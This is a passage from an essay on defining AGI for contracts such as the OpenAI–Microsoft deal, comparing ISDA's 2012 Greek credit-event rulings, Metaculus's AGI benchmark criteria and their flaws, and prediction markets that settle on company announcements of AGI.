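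The old arrangement survived for 17 years, but it depended on repeated trading, which an AGI clause may lack. A bank that sells protection on one borrower may buy it on the next, so it has reason to want a fair reading of the rules. OpenAI and Microsoft had no such reason, because OpenAI would always gain from a finding of AGI and Microsoft would always lose. A panel of people connected to the two companies would probably have split along company lines.

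### Two rulings on Greece

In early 2012 Greece was negotiating a deal in which private investors would swap their bonds for new ones worth less than half as much. On 1 March the European committee ruled unanimously that no credit event had occurred. It had considered whether exempting the European Central Bank from the losses disadvantaged other bondholders in a way that counted as a default, and whether Greece had made a private agreement with bondholders that amounted to a restructuring. The committee left open that it might rule differently if the facts changed, according to ForexLive.

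Within days, about 85% of bondholders had accepted the bond swap, and Greece forced it on the others using collective action clauses, which let a large majority of bondholders bind the rest. On 9 March the same committee ruled, again unanimously, that a credit event had occurred (ISDA, 2012). The definition covered a cut in interest or principal that resulted from a borrower's financial decline. The deciding fact was that Greece had forced all holders to accept the offer, according to ISDA's *Greek Sovereign CDS Credit Event Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2012). The ruling triggered $3.2 billion of credit default swaps, according to GlobalCapital's *ISDA Confirms Greece Credit Event; USD3.2 Bln In CDS Triggered*.

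It was public knowledge on 1 March that Greece couldn't repay its debts in full, but the committee still waited for a specific legal act. The wait probably frustrated investors who had bought protection, but it helped a group of firms with competing interests give two clear answers with no dissenting votes.

AGI has no legal act comparable to Greece's use of collective action clauses. The nearest equivalent is a company's declaration that it has built AGI, but the motives differ. Greece used the clauses because it needed to cut its debt, regardless of the effect on credit default swaps, while OpenAI would have made its declaration largely because of what the contract gave it in return.

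Greece's debt restructuring also exposed a fault in the swap contracts. The payout on a swap depends on the market price of the borrower's bonds after the credit event, and Greece had just replaced most of its old bonds with new ones. ISDA rewrote the definitions in 2014 to fix this and added a new credit event for governments that intervene in failing banks. Novo Banco was an early test of the new event, and the committee couldn't reach the required 80%. GlobalCapital remarked that it is almost impossible to provide for every change in the law or government intervention, even in a market with so much practice.

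Definitions of default have improved case by case. When an awkward case exposes a gap, lawyers revise the definition, and the next case tests the revision. An AGI panel could not learn this way, because a finding that OpenAI had built AGI would permanently change the rights that depended on the question, and a better definition would come too late for both companies.

OpenAI and Microsoft could at least have asked the panel for trial rulings on GPT-4 and GPT-5, with written reasons, while nothing depended on the outcome. Both companies would then have known how its members understood "most" and whether they counted physical work. Rejecting a real declaration would also have set a useful precedent for the next one. But all of these rulings would have been about systems that fell short. Delaware's judges had 17 years of such examples after the Tyson case before Laster found a company that met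 the standard.

### Metaculus's questions about AGI

Forecasters have had to write practical definitions of AGI because they need to know when a prediction has come true. Metaculus, a website where people forecast events and are scored for accuracy, has asked since 2020 when the first "weakly general" AI and the first "general" AI will appear. Both questions require one unified system to pass four tests.

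| Question | Test | Problem with it |
|---|---|---|
| Weakly general AI | Pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize | The Loebner competition no longer runs |
| | Score 90% on puzzles about what a pronoun refers to | Researchers have mostly moved to harder tests |
| | Reach the 75th percentile in SAT mathematics after training on fewer than ten SAT exams | Developers train models on much of the internet |
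| | Explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* within 100 hours of play | Developers have little reason to try |
| General AI | Pass a two-hour Turing test with expert questioning, images and audio | The result depends heavily on the judges |
| | Assemble a detailed model Ferrari from instructions | Many definitions of AGI exclude physical work |
| | Score 90% on average, and at least 75% in every subject, on the MMLU exam | Some of the official answers are wrong |
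| | Solve 90% of interview-level problems in a programming test called APPS | Researchers have mostly moved to harder tests |

The SAT condition is the most outdated. It made sense in 2020 as a way to show that a system could reason instead of remembering answers. By 2026 AI had proved famous theorems, but a model that did so could still fail this condition about school mathematics because its developer had trained it on too many old exam papers. The condition now mainly measures what the developer left out of the training data.

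MMLU, which covers 57 subjects, has a different fault. In 2024, Aryo Gema and colleagues found errors in 57% of the virology questions they checked. A model that knew virology perfectly could miss the 75% mark because some of its correct answers would be scored as wrong.

Traders noticed these problems. On Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, a play-money market, one trader bet against it because of the *Montezuma's Revenge* and "unified system" requirements. The market's creator had tried to add some judgment by also requiring "industry experts" to agree, but another trader refused to bet on those terms because they considered such experts biased. Investors have made much the same objection to the swap committees.

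The tests can also be too easy. Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* raised the worry that a rigid system, unable to develop new abilities for itself, might pass all four parts of the harder question. Traders put the chance that the winning system would fall short of real AGI at 76%, but the estimate is weak evidence because very few people had traded and the market's creator would decide the answer. The worry is still sound, because people chose these tests as signs of general intelligence, and a developer can produce those signs without producing general intelligence.

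On Metaculus, forecasters lose some points when a test becomes obsolete. In a contract worth billions of dollars, Microsoft's lawyers would have insisted that the AI pass even an obsolete test, such as exploring every room of *Montezuma's Revenge*. Drafters who use a list of tests therefore need a rule for replacing obsolete ones, and someone other than the two parties to choose the replacements. They should expect to use that rule, since several of the eight tests above became outdated in about six years.

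### Markets on an announcement

Prediction markets can avoid defining AGI by settling only on whether a company announces it. Traders buy a contract that pays $1 if the event happens, so a price of 15 cents implies a chance of about 15%. Three such markets had the following terms.

| Market | What counts | Chance implied by the price |
|---|---|---|
| Any company, listed by Solflare | An official and explicit statement that the company has achieved AGI | 64% before 2029, 73% before 2031 |
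| OpenAI, listed by Solflare | An announcement by OpenAI that it has attained AGI | 15% before 2027, 44% before 2030 (April 2026) |
| OpenAI, on Polymarket | An announcement by OpenAI before 2027 that it has achieved AGI | 12% (early June 2026) |

Among these prediction markets, Solflare's *When will any company achieve AGI?* has the most careful rules, which exclude phrases such as "AGI-like" and "near-AGI". The rules in Solflare's *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?* are much shorter and name OpenAI as the only source for the outcome. Polymarket's market allows several sources. ClearMarket grades how clearly markets define their outcomes, and its listing *Will OpenAI announce it has achieved AGI before 2027?* gave Polymarket's market a C because no rule covers disagreement between those sources.

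It is unclear how any of these markets treated Brockman's remarks in September 2026, but under their rules the first two probably should not have paid out. Siegler quotes him as calling it "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era", but he made no formal declaration.

Polymarket's case is harder, because news outlets differed over how firm Brockman's claim was, and a trader on either side could have cited several. Polymarket settles its markets through a system called UMA. An approved user proposes an outcome, and if someone disputes it, the holders of a digital token vote, even though they may have bet on the market themselves.

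Reuters reported that Altman had gone further on a podcast in late 2025, saying "we built AGI". The following spring, traders in the two OpenAI markets still put the chance of an announcement before 2027 at only 12–15%. Either the markets opened too late to count the remark, or traders thought a chief executive's loose remark on a podcast wasn't an official announcement. In the second case, they probably treated Brockman's welcome to "the AGI era" the same way.

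A market like this can work without revealing anything about AGI. It would pay out if OpenAI made a formal but false claim about an ordinary chatbot, but not if OpenAI built AGI and kept it secret. Unlike the October 2025 agreement, the markets include no check on whether the claim is true, so people inside OpenAI could decide the result of a bet by choosing their words and know it before anyone else.
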